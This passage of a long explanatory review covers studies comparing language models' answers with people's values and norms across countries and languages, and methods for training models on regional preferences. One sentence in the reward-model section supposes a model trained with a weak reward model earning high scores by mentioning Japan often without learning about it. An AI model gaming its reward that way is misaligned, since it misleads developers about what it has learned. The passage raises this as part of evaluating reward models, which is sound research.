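In the July 2024 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues based their main results on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They concluded from a world map of GPT-4's scores that the model was close to human preferences in languages such as English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese, and further away in Hindi and Somali, a pattern they called "language inequality". In the final version, they found no strong evidence that models do worse in minor languages. They correlated each model's misalignment score in a language with that language's number of speakers. Across the 19 models,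 the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant.

The main difference between the two versions is that Jin and colleagues asked a more precise question in the final one. In the July 2024 version, they picked out languages with high and low scores on a map, while in the final version they tested whether languages with fewer speakers scored worse across the whole list. The earlier examples didn't fit that pattern either, since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and Hungarian only about 13 million. Newer models don't explain the change, because both versions used the same June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, and its correlation in the final version was 0.02. The researchers also cut the scenarios from about 1,000 to 460 and switched from scoring countries to scoring languages, so the results for some languages may also have shifted.

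The two findings are compatible, because a model can match people better in some languages than in others without doing worse in small languages generally. A modest disadvantage for small languages is still possible, since with 107 languages a correlation weaker than about 0.19 is hard to distinguish from zero. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text a model learned from. Hausa, for example, has many times more speakers than Danish but far less writing online. A test based on the amount of training text might find a disadvantage that this one didn't.

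A model with a weak grasp of the language can also easily choose between two groups. In the July 2024 version, the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations in each language. In most languages all of them made sense, but in Zulu some were repetitive nonsense. A model could match the human percentages in Zulu by luck without understanding the dilemma, and MultiTP's misalignment score would not show this.

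### Does it help to ask in the local language?

MultiTP gives little sign that prompting a model in a particular language brings its answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. The language of the prompt clearly changed Llama 3.1 70B's choices, but not along recognisable cultural lines. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by these choices, Dutch ended up with Tamil, Yoruba and Hawaiian, German with Bengali and Swahili, and English with Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

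Three studies of survey questions compared a change of language with other ways of steering a model, and they reached different conclusions.

| | Durmus and colleagues | *LLMs and Cultural Values* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, from Anthropic | Ten, tested in 2024–25 | Eight, including GPT-5 |
| Languages other than English | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Form of the answers | Probability of each option | One option, 12 runs | Percentages stated by the model |
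| Score | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Correlation of average answers | Wasserstein similarity |
| Local language alone | Didn't bring the model closest to speakers' opinions | Helped less than naming the country | Usually helped |
| Local language and named country | Not tested | No better than naming the country in English | Usually better than naming the country in English |

Durmus and colleagues found that even when asked in Russian, their model gave answers closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. In one example, they asked whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. In English, the model replied that most Turks would probably say yes, and 57% of Turkish respondents had said yes. When asked in Turkish, with no country named, the model defended free speech.

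Liu and colleagues report that switching to the local language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Average similarity to Chinese opinion across the eight models was 0.812 with a neutral English prompt, 0.837 with a neutral Chinese prompt, 0.836 with an English prompt that named the country, and 0.859 with a Chinese prompt that named the country. The corresponding figures for Germany were 0.841, 0.861, 0.861 and 0.877. These gains are small, since a gain of 0.02 on a four-option question is equivalent to moving 6% of the answers by one step.

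The average also hides a difference between models. When the English prompt already named the country, switching language raised GPT-5's score for China from 0.895 to 0.898 and its score for Germany by 0.0001. GPT-5 was the strongest model in Liu's study, and in these two cases it behaved as *LLMs and Cultural Values* would predict, since naming the country had nearly all the effect. In the 82% figure, a rise of 0.0001 counts the same as a rise of 0.05, which makes the effect look more uniform than it is.

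The choice of countries probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Liu and colleagues included only countries where the World Values Survey used a single language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* pairs Hindi with India, where a national sample includes speakers of many other languages. Even if prompting a model in Hindi made it answer exactly as Hindi speakers do, its answers might not move closer to the Indian average.

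The scores could also give different results for the same answers. A correlation measures whether a model gives higher answers to the questions on which people give higher answers. If people average 2, 3 and 4 on three questions and a model averages 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is one point too low on every question. A correlation of averages also ignores how the answers are spread, as the mean did for model B. If a prompt in Chinese led a model to state more even percentages without changing the averages, Liu's score could rise while the correlation stayed the same.

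The age of the models is a weaker explanation because both studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. In Liu's study, prompting in Chinese improved all three models' scores for China, whether or not the prompt named the country. The form of the answers is harder to rule out. A model asked what percentage of people hold each view may draw on training text about a country in that country's language, while a model asked to pick a single answer as "a Chinese person" may produce a stereotype in any language. Researchers could test this by collecting both kinds of answer from the same models in the same languages and scoring them the same way.

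## How recent models compare with people in different countries

In September 2026, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling published two results that seem to conflict. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, they asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour. Within each society, the models mostly ranked behaviours correctly by acceptability. But their answers made the societies look far more alike than they are, and often didn't show which ones were stricter.

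### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

The regional baselines come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which questioned 25,422 people in 2023 and 2024. It combines 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and kissing, with ten situations, such as a party. Participants rated each combination from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then named a society, asked each model five times to estimate the average rating respondents there would give, and averaged the replies.

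| Model | Correlation within a society | Average error, in points | Correlation between societies | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 47% |

The researchers calculated the correlation within a society by comparing a model's estimates with people's ratings across all 150 scenarios, one society at a time. They calculated the correlation between societies by comparing estimates with ratings across the 90 societies, one scenario at a time. Only the second calculation tests whether a model can tell societies apart.

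The researchers also compared the models with individual respondents by measuring how far each person's ratings were from the average of everyone else in the same society. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the average than 82% of respondents in a typical society, and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%. So the models estimate a society's norms about as well as many of its members do, though the figures for individual societies ranged from 2% to 99%.

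How well a model distinguished societies varied greatly with the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that people criticise as vulgar. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in these behaviours, but they call this provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. No model reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in English or Arabic.

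The models did little better with differences over time. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated change with the change between two real surveys. Gemini got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, while three other models got it right for 46% to 52%. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%.

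Some of the mismatch could come from the human data, because the samples were not random and on average 70% of each society's participants were students. But students' ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples. On three values that representative surveys also measure, such as belief in God, the samples' country averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from the surveys. Chance variation among respondents explains little of the mismatch, since perfect estimates would still have reached an average correlation of about 0.90 with these data.

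### Why both results can hold

Suppose that surveys in three countries give the average ratings below. A model's estimates are in brackets.

| Scenario | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.2 (2.0) | 1.8 (1.8) | 1.4 (1.6) |
| Singing on a bus | −1.0 (−0.7) | −0.4 (−0.4) | 0.2 (−0.1) |
| Laughing at a funeral | −2.2 (−2.0) | −1.8 (−1.8) | −1.4 (−1.6) |

The model's estimates are all within 0.3 points of the true figures on a scale five points wide, and the correlation within each country is above 0.99. But every estimate for countries A and C is halfway between the true figure and the three-country average, so the model halves every difference between countries.

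A model that gave B's figures for every country would still have a correlation above 0.97 within each one, because people in all three agree that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. A high correlation within a society is therefore mostly evidence that a model reflects what societies have in common.

The model in the example at least puts the countries in the right order. The real models often did not, and this is a more serious fault than the small differences. For one scenario, suppose a model's average across all societies is correct. Let r be its correlation between societies and s the spread of its estimates as a share of the survey's spread. Its mean squared error, measured in units of the survey's variance between societies, is

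1 + s² − 2rs

With GPT-5's average figures (r = 0.27 and s = 0.49), this comes to 0.98. A model that gave every society the same estimate would have s = 0 and an error of 1, so on a scenario with these figures GPT-5's distinctions between societies barely reduce the error. If a developer stretched the estimates until their spread matched the survey's, s would be 1 and the error would rise to 1.46. So telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would make its estimates worse unless it also got better at identifying which societies are strict.

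### Three errors that "cultural bias" can mean

Researchers and journalists often use "cultural bias" for several different errors. Suppose people rate a behaviour from 1 to 5, and the average is 2 in one country and 4 in another. A model could go wrong in any of these ways:

- It gives a wrong average for a country. For instance, it estimates 2.5 and 4.5. Both figures are too high, but the difference between the countries is right.
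- It shows too little difference between countries, with estimates of 2.8 and 3.2.
- It shows too little variety within a country. It gets both averages right, but when a researcher asks it to play a hundred people from the first country, all of them answer 2, whereas real people's answers run from 1 to 5.

If a model's answers differ too little between countries, its averages for some countries must be wrong, but the averages can also be wrong without the differences being too small. Variety within a country is a separate matter, because an average doesn't show it.

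Eriksson and colleagues found that the four models they tested gave inaccurate averages that differed too little between countries. All four rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. The researchers asked the models only for averages, so the results don't show whether the models understate disagreement within a society.

### Averages that are wrong in a consistent direction

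*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, examines whether models misjudge some countries' morals more than others'. Mohammad Atari, who led the earlier "Which Humans?" study, wrote it with Aliah Zewail and two others. It uses a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The researchers had answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, on a scale from 1 to 5, and adjusted them to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question ten times, to predict how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

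In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report that the GPT models were more accurate about Western societies and especially inaccurate about the Middle East. The models tended to overestimate how much moral concern people express in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity.

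The team repeated the test in local languages with the models and 4,666 new participants in nine countries. The models again underestimated moral concern outside the West, as they did on a different moral questionnaire covering 63 countries. These checks make it unlikely that English prompts or one set of questions caused the result. However, the team recruited the main sample online, so it may overrepresent educated people with international connections.

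These errors in the averages can also shrink the differences between countries, depending on the true averages. Suppose a model's average is 0.2 points too high for the United States and 0.3 points too low for Nigeria. If the true averages are 3.6 and 4.2, the model's averages are 3.8 and 3.9, and a gap of 0.6 points shrinks to 0.1. But if both true averages are 3.9, the same errors create a gap of 0.5 points where none exists. A researcher who reports only the size of each country's error can't tell these cases apart.

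Other comparisons are more favourable to recent models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that correlations with people's moral judgments were near or below zero for many older or smaller models, but much higher for advanced models trained to follow instructions. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on moral questions from the World Values Survey (55 countries) and Pew's surveys (39 countries), and found that the best models' answers closely matched people's. Both papers found that models matched people in Western countries better than people elsewhere. Close agreement with surveys can be consistent with the everyday-norms results, because if people nearly everywhere condemn one act more than another, a model can score well by reproducing that order.

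Models developed outside the United States can still lean toward American values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used a moral questionnaire to compare Chinese and American models with people in both countries, and concluded that US values persist in the Chinese models.

### Differences that shrink and differences that grow

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini answers as people in a country do when it is asked in their language without any mention of the country. They had it rate, from 1 to 10, how justifiable acts such as divorce or tax cheating are, using questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They asked each question ten times in every language that interviewers had used in a country. Where there were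 several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

The model's answers varied by language, but not by language family. They matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The researchers also measured how far apart each pair of countries was in people's answers and in the model's. WEIRD countries were closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers than in people's. Countries within each group were mostly as far apart as in people's answers, or slightly further apart. So the model did not pull all countries evenly towards one average, as in the three-country example.

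The design accounts for some of this because, as in MultiTP, the model can't tell apart countries that share a language. But shared languages can't explain the differences between subjects:

- On cheating, bribery and fare dodging, the model condemned the acts almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people did.
- On subjects such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries, with larger errors for the other countries.
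- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, its answers were off in a consistent direction for non-WEIRD countries, but not for WEIRD ones.
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

A single score for "moral diversity" would average the exaggerated differences over political violence with the missing differences over bribery, and hide both.

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the newer, 36-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to a small and a large model from each of three families: Llama (American), Mistral (European) and Qwen (Chinese). Each prompt named one of 19 cultural contexts, and each model answered 50 times per context. People's answers differed most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers on authority and loyalty differed little between contexts.

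To check whether naming a culture changed a model's answers, Münker tested whether they differed more between cultures than chance variation among the 50 runs would explain. They did on only two of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Qwen2.5 7B. His conclusion that models make moral cultures too uniform therefore fits Mistral 7B much better than Qwen2.5 7B. However, Qwen's result does not show that the differences were large enough or matched those between people. If a model gives nearly identical answers in all 50 runs, even a tiny difference between cultures can pass the test.

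Larger models weren't consistently closer to people. Mistral's large model did far better than its small one, but Qwen's large model did worse than its small one. All the models did poorly on Japan. Münker's distances are useful only for such rankings, because one of them is 4.335, and two answers on a 1-to-5 scale can differ by at most 4 points.

### Predicting one person at a time

Researchers need individual people's answers as well as averages to see whether a model shows too little variety within a country. SocioBench has individual answers, and Wang and colleagues had each model play one respondent at a time (for example, a 31-year-old Australian woman with a partner and no religion). GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model of similar size each matched the respondent's answer about 38.5% of the time, compared with 33% for the weakest model and 22% for random guessing. Letting two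 Qwen models reason before answering raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy was generally lower for respondents in Africa than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania.

Even a model with perfect knowledge of a country could do no better than these low figures without more information about each person. In the earlier care-home example, people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers. A model that matched this split exactly, but didn't know who held which view, would be right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always gave the most common answer would be right 50% of the time. A model can therefore raise its accuracy by leaving out minority views, and an accuracy of 38% doesn't show whether it did.

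A separate comparison by Wang and colleagues of how often people and models picked each option gives better evidence on variety. People's answers were already concentrated on a few options, and most models concentrated theirs further, Llama 3.3 70B most of all. Qwen3-32B spread its answers more evenly than people did. But the researchers pooled respondents from many countries, so the missing variety could be within countries, between them or both. *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, discussed in the first section, provides more direct evidence that preference training can reduce variety, especially outside WEIRD countries.

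### Scoring advice instead of multiple choice

People tend to describe a problem to a chatbot and ask what to do, and rarely ask it to rate kissing in a park from −2.5 to +2.5. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,023 such problems from a popular Danish radio programme, in which a panel of usually three guests advises listeners. In one, a woman learns that her partner still goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend, but only because she asked. The models were given each problem in Danish with a request for advice, and their answers could take any form.

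The researchers used one language model to list the actions each answer recommended or advised against, and another to match these with the panel's. Suppose the panel advises the woman to explain how she feels and not to forbid the walks, while a model advises her to explain how she feels and to suggest meeting the ex-girlfriend. They agree on one action, and each mentions one that the other doesn't.

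The score is the average of two figures. The first is the number of matched actions on which the panel and model agree, divided by the total number of actions on both lists. In the example this is 1 out of 4, or 0.25. The second is the share of matched actions on which both give the same advice, for or against. In the example it is 1, so the overall score is about 0.63.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
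| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large (from a Danish company) | 0.484 |

These scores are better than they look. The first figure's denominator counts the actions in both lists, so two identical lists score only 0.5 if each action has one match, and the highest overall score is then 0.75, not 1. The formula also penalises long answers. If a panel suggests eight actions and a model matches six of them, the first figure is 0.38 when the model also lists eight and 0.25 when it lists 16. Mistral Small gave shorter, more general advice than the larger Mistral model, so its lead may be due more to brevity than to a better understanding of Danish norms.

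The panellists are often celebrities speaking on air, who may avoid controversial opinions. The researchers also did not check whether their final score agrees with people's judgments of similarity. The test doesn't measure any of the three errors directly. It has no distribution of Danish opinion for comparison, and it covers only Denmark, so a model that disagrees with the Danish panel might disagree just as much with a Brazilian one. The test is still useful because it examines the advice users actually receive, which a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict.

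### Whether newer models do better

| Study | Models | People | Error it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 societies | Wrong averages; too little difference between countries |
| Zewail and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini Pro | 48 countries | Wrong averages |
| Vicario and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Countries in the two values surveys | Wrong averages; too little difference between WEIRD and other countries |
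| Münker | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 19 cultural contexts | Wrong averages; too little difference between countries |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen3 and others | 25 to 39 countries per topic | Too little variety, but not clearly within countries |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and others | Danish radio panels | Advice that differs from the panel's |

Most of these models are old. Many people have used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both date from 2024, so their results don't show how the best current models perform. Eriksson and colleagues tested the newest models in the table, but even those have successors. The team used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help prepare the paper.

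Recent models clearly match surveys more closely than the early, small ones whose correlations were near zero, but this progress doesn't guarantee that each new model will do better. GPT-5.4 came out about seven months after GPT-5 and did slightly worse on all four measures of everyday norms. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4 never did. A fair test would give both models the same 150 scenarios with the same reasoning settings.

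## Training models on regional preferences

Some researchers use data from particular countries to correct models' errors about those countries. A developer can train a separate model for each country, usually by leaving the original model unchanged and adding a small set of new parameters called an adapter. Data from one country then can't distort another country's model, but each country needs enough data of its own, and somebody has to decide which model a user gets. A developer can also train one steerable model on all the data, with the country named in each example. That model may apply what it learns about one country to another with little data, which can make its answers about the second country better or worse. A third option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its answers, either by changing the prompt or by adjusting the percentages afterwards. This takes little compute,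 but it suits survey questions better than advice, which has no percentages to adjust.

### From a survey answer to a training example

PLURAL, released in July 2026, is a training dataset that language models wrote from people's survey answers. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with the joint 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practices, such as attending religious services. They then drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

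One of these people is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The surveys ask whether respondents have joined, might join or would never join an unofficial strike, and she was evidently against joining one. The researchers gave a language model her demographic details, a group of survey questions and her answers to them, and asked it to invent five situations in which she might ask a chatbot for advice, each with a reply she would prefer and one she would reject.

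In one of the situations, her co-workers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month at their factory, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred reply tells her not to join, and the rejected reply tells her to join. A model then expanded both replies into several paragraphs. The preferred reply now suggests reporting the dangers to the personnel department or a government agency, while the rejected one argues that management can't fire everyone. The prompt and the two replies form one training example for DPO.

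The woman's survey answers supplied only the position, and the model added the accidents and the arguments, so training on this example also teaches reasons she may never have had. The researchers also told the model to take sides and argue strongly for both positions, so mild doubts about strikes could produce much the same example as strong opposition. The same process turns a survey answer that bribery is justifiable into advice defending bribery, and the researchers leave it to others to decide whether a model should learn from such advice.

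The paper reports about 500,000 examples, though five for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000. All are in English, to keep differences in language separate from differences in values. The researchers read 50 examples and found that 98% fitted the survey answers. A few contained cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### Whether differences survive the rewriting

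To check that national differences remained, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers, compared with 20% for guessing. For the synthetic data, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the rejected reply's numbers from the preferred reply's, and averaged the differences for each person. Using these averages, the classifier was right 78.0% of the time.

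The subtraction matters because the model that wrote the examples knew each person's country. If it had put rice fields in every Indian example, a classifier could have recognised India without learning anything about Indian values. The subtraction largely removes details that appear in both replies, but not national clichés that appear only in preferred replies.

To check variety within countries, the researchers measured how far apart each pair of respondents was before and after the rewriting. They divided each set of distances by its own average, because the original answers and the synthetic replies have different units. The two sets then had a similar spread, with a mismatch of about 5% of the average distance. Halving every difference between people would not have changed this result, so the check shows that the rewriting didn't flatten one country much more than another, but not how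 much variety remained overall.

### What the 27.7% measures

The researchers used DPO to train adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe on top of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned from about 18,000 examples. They tested the models against GLOBE, a survey of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, published in 2004. It places each society on nine dimensions, including acceptance of unequal power and emphasis on performance. The models answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit, and GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7. The error for a country is

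mean absolute error = (1/9) × Σ |model's average score − country's score|

where the sum covers the nine dimensions. For India the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, a reduction of 27.7%. This was the largest gain, and Japan's 15.7% was the smallest. The paper's abstract calls the 27.7% an improvement over "strong baselines", but the comparison is with the original Llama model. Telling that model the user's country cut its error by 1.4% to 6.3%, so PLURAL's lead over a one-line prompt is somewhat smaller than the headline figure. In two Qwen models that the team trained for Brazil, the error fell by only 6% to 7%.

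Much of the gain also seems to depend little on the particular country. The five trained models differ from one another by an average of 0.089 points, only 18% of the 0.494-point average difference between the countries' true profiles. The Indian model's error for India is 0.943, so if another country's model is within 0.089 points of it, that model's error for India can be at most 1.032. That would still be about 21% below the original model's error, so roughly three quarters of the Indian gain would remain without any Indian data. Scoring each country's model against the other four countries' profiles would show how much each model learned about its own country.

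The survey answers helped reduce the error. When the researchers used the same process with invented Indian personas instead of survey respondents, the error fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for an equal number of PLURAL examples. A plausible explanation is that people in all five countries differ from Llama in similar ways, and that the models learned these shared differences more easily than the national ones. Training the model to copy preferred replies, without the rejected ones, retained up to 30% of the variation between countries.

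### How training can exaggerate a majority

DPO can also reduce variety within a country, even if the training data preserve it. Suppose that a share p of the examples favours position A over position B. If training ran until it fitted these examples perfectly, it would multiply the model's odds of giving A rather than B by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its original version. Agarwal and colleagues used 0.1, a common value. If 60% of examples favour A, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started out evenly divided would then give A about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would give A 60% of the time, as in the data.

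Real training stops well before a perfect fit, and PLURAL's examples vary from person to person, so the effect will be weaker. But training still pushes the model towards the majority. The GLOBE test can't detect this because it compares only averages.

### Judges in India, Brazil and Japan

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people through Prolific for a blind test. Each saw ten dilemmas with replies from two models and chose the reply more typical of values commonly held in their country. One dilemma was whether to apply for a senior job in competition with several colleagues. One model's reply was to apply confidently, and the other's was to hold back to protect relationships with those colleagues.

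| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The figures are estimated chances that a judge would pick the PLURAL model's reply. The two Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment are not clearly different from 50%. PLURAL's lead over Community Alignment in India isn't due to a larger dataset, since the Community Alignment model there had three times as many training examples.

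The percentages probably overstate how often users would notice a difference, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas, out of 900, on which the two models' GLOBE scores differed most. The judges were also far from representative, and 52 of the 68 Indian judges were under 30.

The judges reported the norms they perceived, whereas PLURAL comes from people's own values. One Japanese judge wrote that Japan prizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Judges may also respond to local detail instead of values. One called a reply "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion.

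### Training on choices people actually made

Synthetic examples avoid the cost of recruiting thousands of people, but other projects start from people's real choices between replies. Oh and colleagues trained a reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM. A developer could steer a language model by choosing which reward model to train it with, but the researchers tested only the reward models.

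Their method uses a general reward model to decide which choices to learn from. It discards most of those that the general model already predicts, because they reveal little about the country. It also gives less weight to choices that the general model strongly contradicts, since these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. If a person preferred A to B, the choice gets the weight

weight = min(1, e^((r(A) − r(B)) / c))

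where r is the general model's score and c controls how quickly the weight falls. With c at 1, a preferred reply that scores one point below the rejected one gets a weight of 0.37. If it scores four points below, the weight is 0.02. The rule may protect a small dataset from careless answers, but it also mutes a country's strongest disagreements with everyone else.

An older reward model predicted 58.6% of choices by people held out of training. Ordinary training on each country's data raised its accuracy to 62.1%, and the full method raised it to 63.4% after tuning. With a newer starting model, ordinary training reached 62.9%, weighting without discarding anything reached 63.0%, and the full method did worse than ordinary training. The method is therefore promising for the older model but makes little difference for the newer one.

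In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead trained five language models on Community Alignment, one for each country in the dataset. They added explanations of why a person with a given background might prefer one reply. Annotators had explained many of their own choices, but a language model wrote these explanations, using five psychological frameworks that included personality traits, cultural dimensions and moral values. Each trained model writes a similar explanation before it answers.

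Every model received a person's age, education and other details. Its overall score combines its scores on personality, cultural norms, opinions and morality. The averages across the five countries show what each step added.

| Model | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| CultureLLM, trained on survey data | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 0.492 |
| Llama trained to copy preferred replies | 0.595 |
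| The same, then DPO | 0.625 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no further training | 0.631 |
| DPO with general explanations | 0.643 |
| DPO with explanations from the frameworks (PALMs) | 0.686 |

Dey and colleagues report an average relative gain of 8.59% over the best competing model in each country. The gain over Gemini ranged from 2% in France to 14% in India. Most of the improvement over the original Llama model came from ordinary training on people's choices, and the psychological explanations added less. CultureLLM's low score suggests that training on surveys doesn't always help, but the models may differ in more than their training data.

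### Correcting answers without training

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues simulated a country's survey answers without changing the model's parameters. They turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short written descriptions. The model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers for the country.

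The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on Britain and nine countries at the edges of the map. For most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted national averages better than naming the country or using personas based on age, education and similar details. Predictions improved most for underrepresented countries such as Ghana. But the models' answers still varied far less than people's, so the researchers added a correction.

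Raising the temperature spreads answers out, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore calculate a new share for each option k:

new share ∝ (old share)^(1/T) × e^(b × k)

T is the temperature, and b tilts the answers just enough to restore the original average. The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model calls a care home acceptable (scored 1) 1% of the time, says it depends (scored 2) 49% of the time and calls it unacceptable (scored 3) 50% of the time, for an average of 2.49. Setting the temperature T to 4 without the tilt changes the shares to 16%, 42% and 42% and lowers the average to 2.26. Adding the tilt changes them to 8%, 35% and 57% and restores the average to 2.49.

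The researchers set T for each question using all the other questions, so a question's own answers never influenced its correction. The corrected spread was much closer to people's. However, the correction can't fix a wrong average, and the method needs an existing survey of the country, which it can then extend to new questions.

### Whether reward models recognise cultural differences

Before spending money on training, a developer needs to know whether the reward model can recognise a suitable reply. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called CARB. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, with each culture's prompts in its own language. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one suitable reply out of four.

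The best model, Qwen3-235B, was right 76.5% of the time. Models did well on safety and worst on values, where the prompts come from the World Values Survey. As in NormAd, each prompt has a single correct reply, even where people in a country disagree.

The researchers also changed the replies to see what the scores depended on. A good reward model should change its score when a reply gets a custom wrong, but hardly at all when the reply is only reworded. The stronger models did this. The weaker models' scores changed more when the researchers reworded a reply, changed its language or removed the culture's name. A language model trained with a weak reward model could therefore get high scores by mentioning Japan often, without learning anything about it.

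CARB helps predict the results of training. Across 17 versions of a language model, each trained with a different reward model, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results on cultural tests, while scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. The tests mainly measure knowledge, so CARB may be worse at predicting how closely a trained model matches a country's values.

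The team then trained reward models to write out cultural criteria before choosing a reply. This raised the CARB score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 62.6% to 78.8%. But a rival method rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the team retrained it on their data, so most of the gain may come from the data rather than the criteria.

### Whether gains transfer

A gain is more convincing if it also appears on a test that has little in common with the training data.

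| Project | Data used | Least related test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Values surveys | GLOBE dilemmas | Error 16% to 28% below the original model's |
| Oh and colleagues | PRISM | GlobalOpinionQA, four countries | Similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 |
| Dey and colleagues | Community Alignment | PersonalizedRewardBench, a test of predicting individuals' preferences | 66.9% correct, against 64.4% for a specialised reward model |
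| Abels and colleagues | World Values Survey | Other questions in the same survey | Lower error in most cases |

PLURAL's test is the most demanding because GLOBE has different questions, respondents and dimensions. The test of value personas is the easiest because the same people answered its new questions in the same interview, and some of these questions are closely related to those used to build the personas. A persona that describes how important God is to someone will help a model predict how important religion is to them.

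Oh and colleagues chose their four countries after seeing the PRISM results. They left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there, so the average probably overstates the benefit. Even among the four, Australia's score fell slightly.

Dey and colleagues also tested their models on PRISM, where the Brazilian model was right 68.7% of the time and Gemini 63.5%. Agarwal and colleagues count only one respondent from Brazil in PRISM and nine from India, so the Brazilian figure may reflect one person's tastes.

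### What a model can lose

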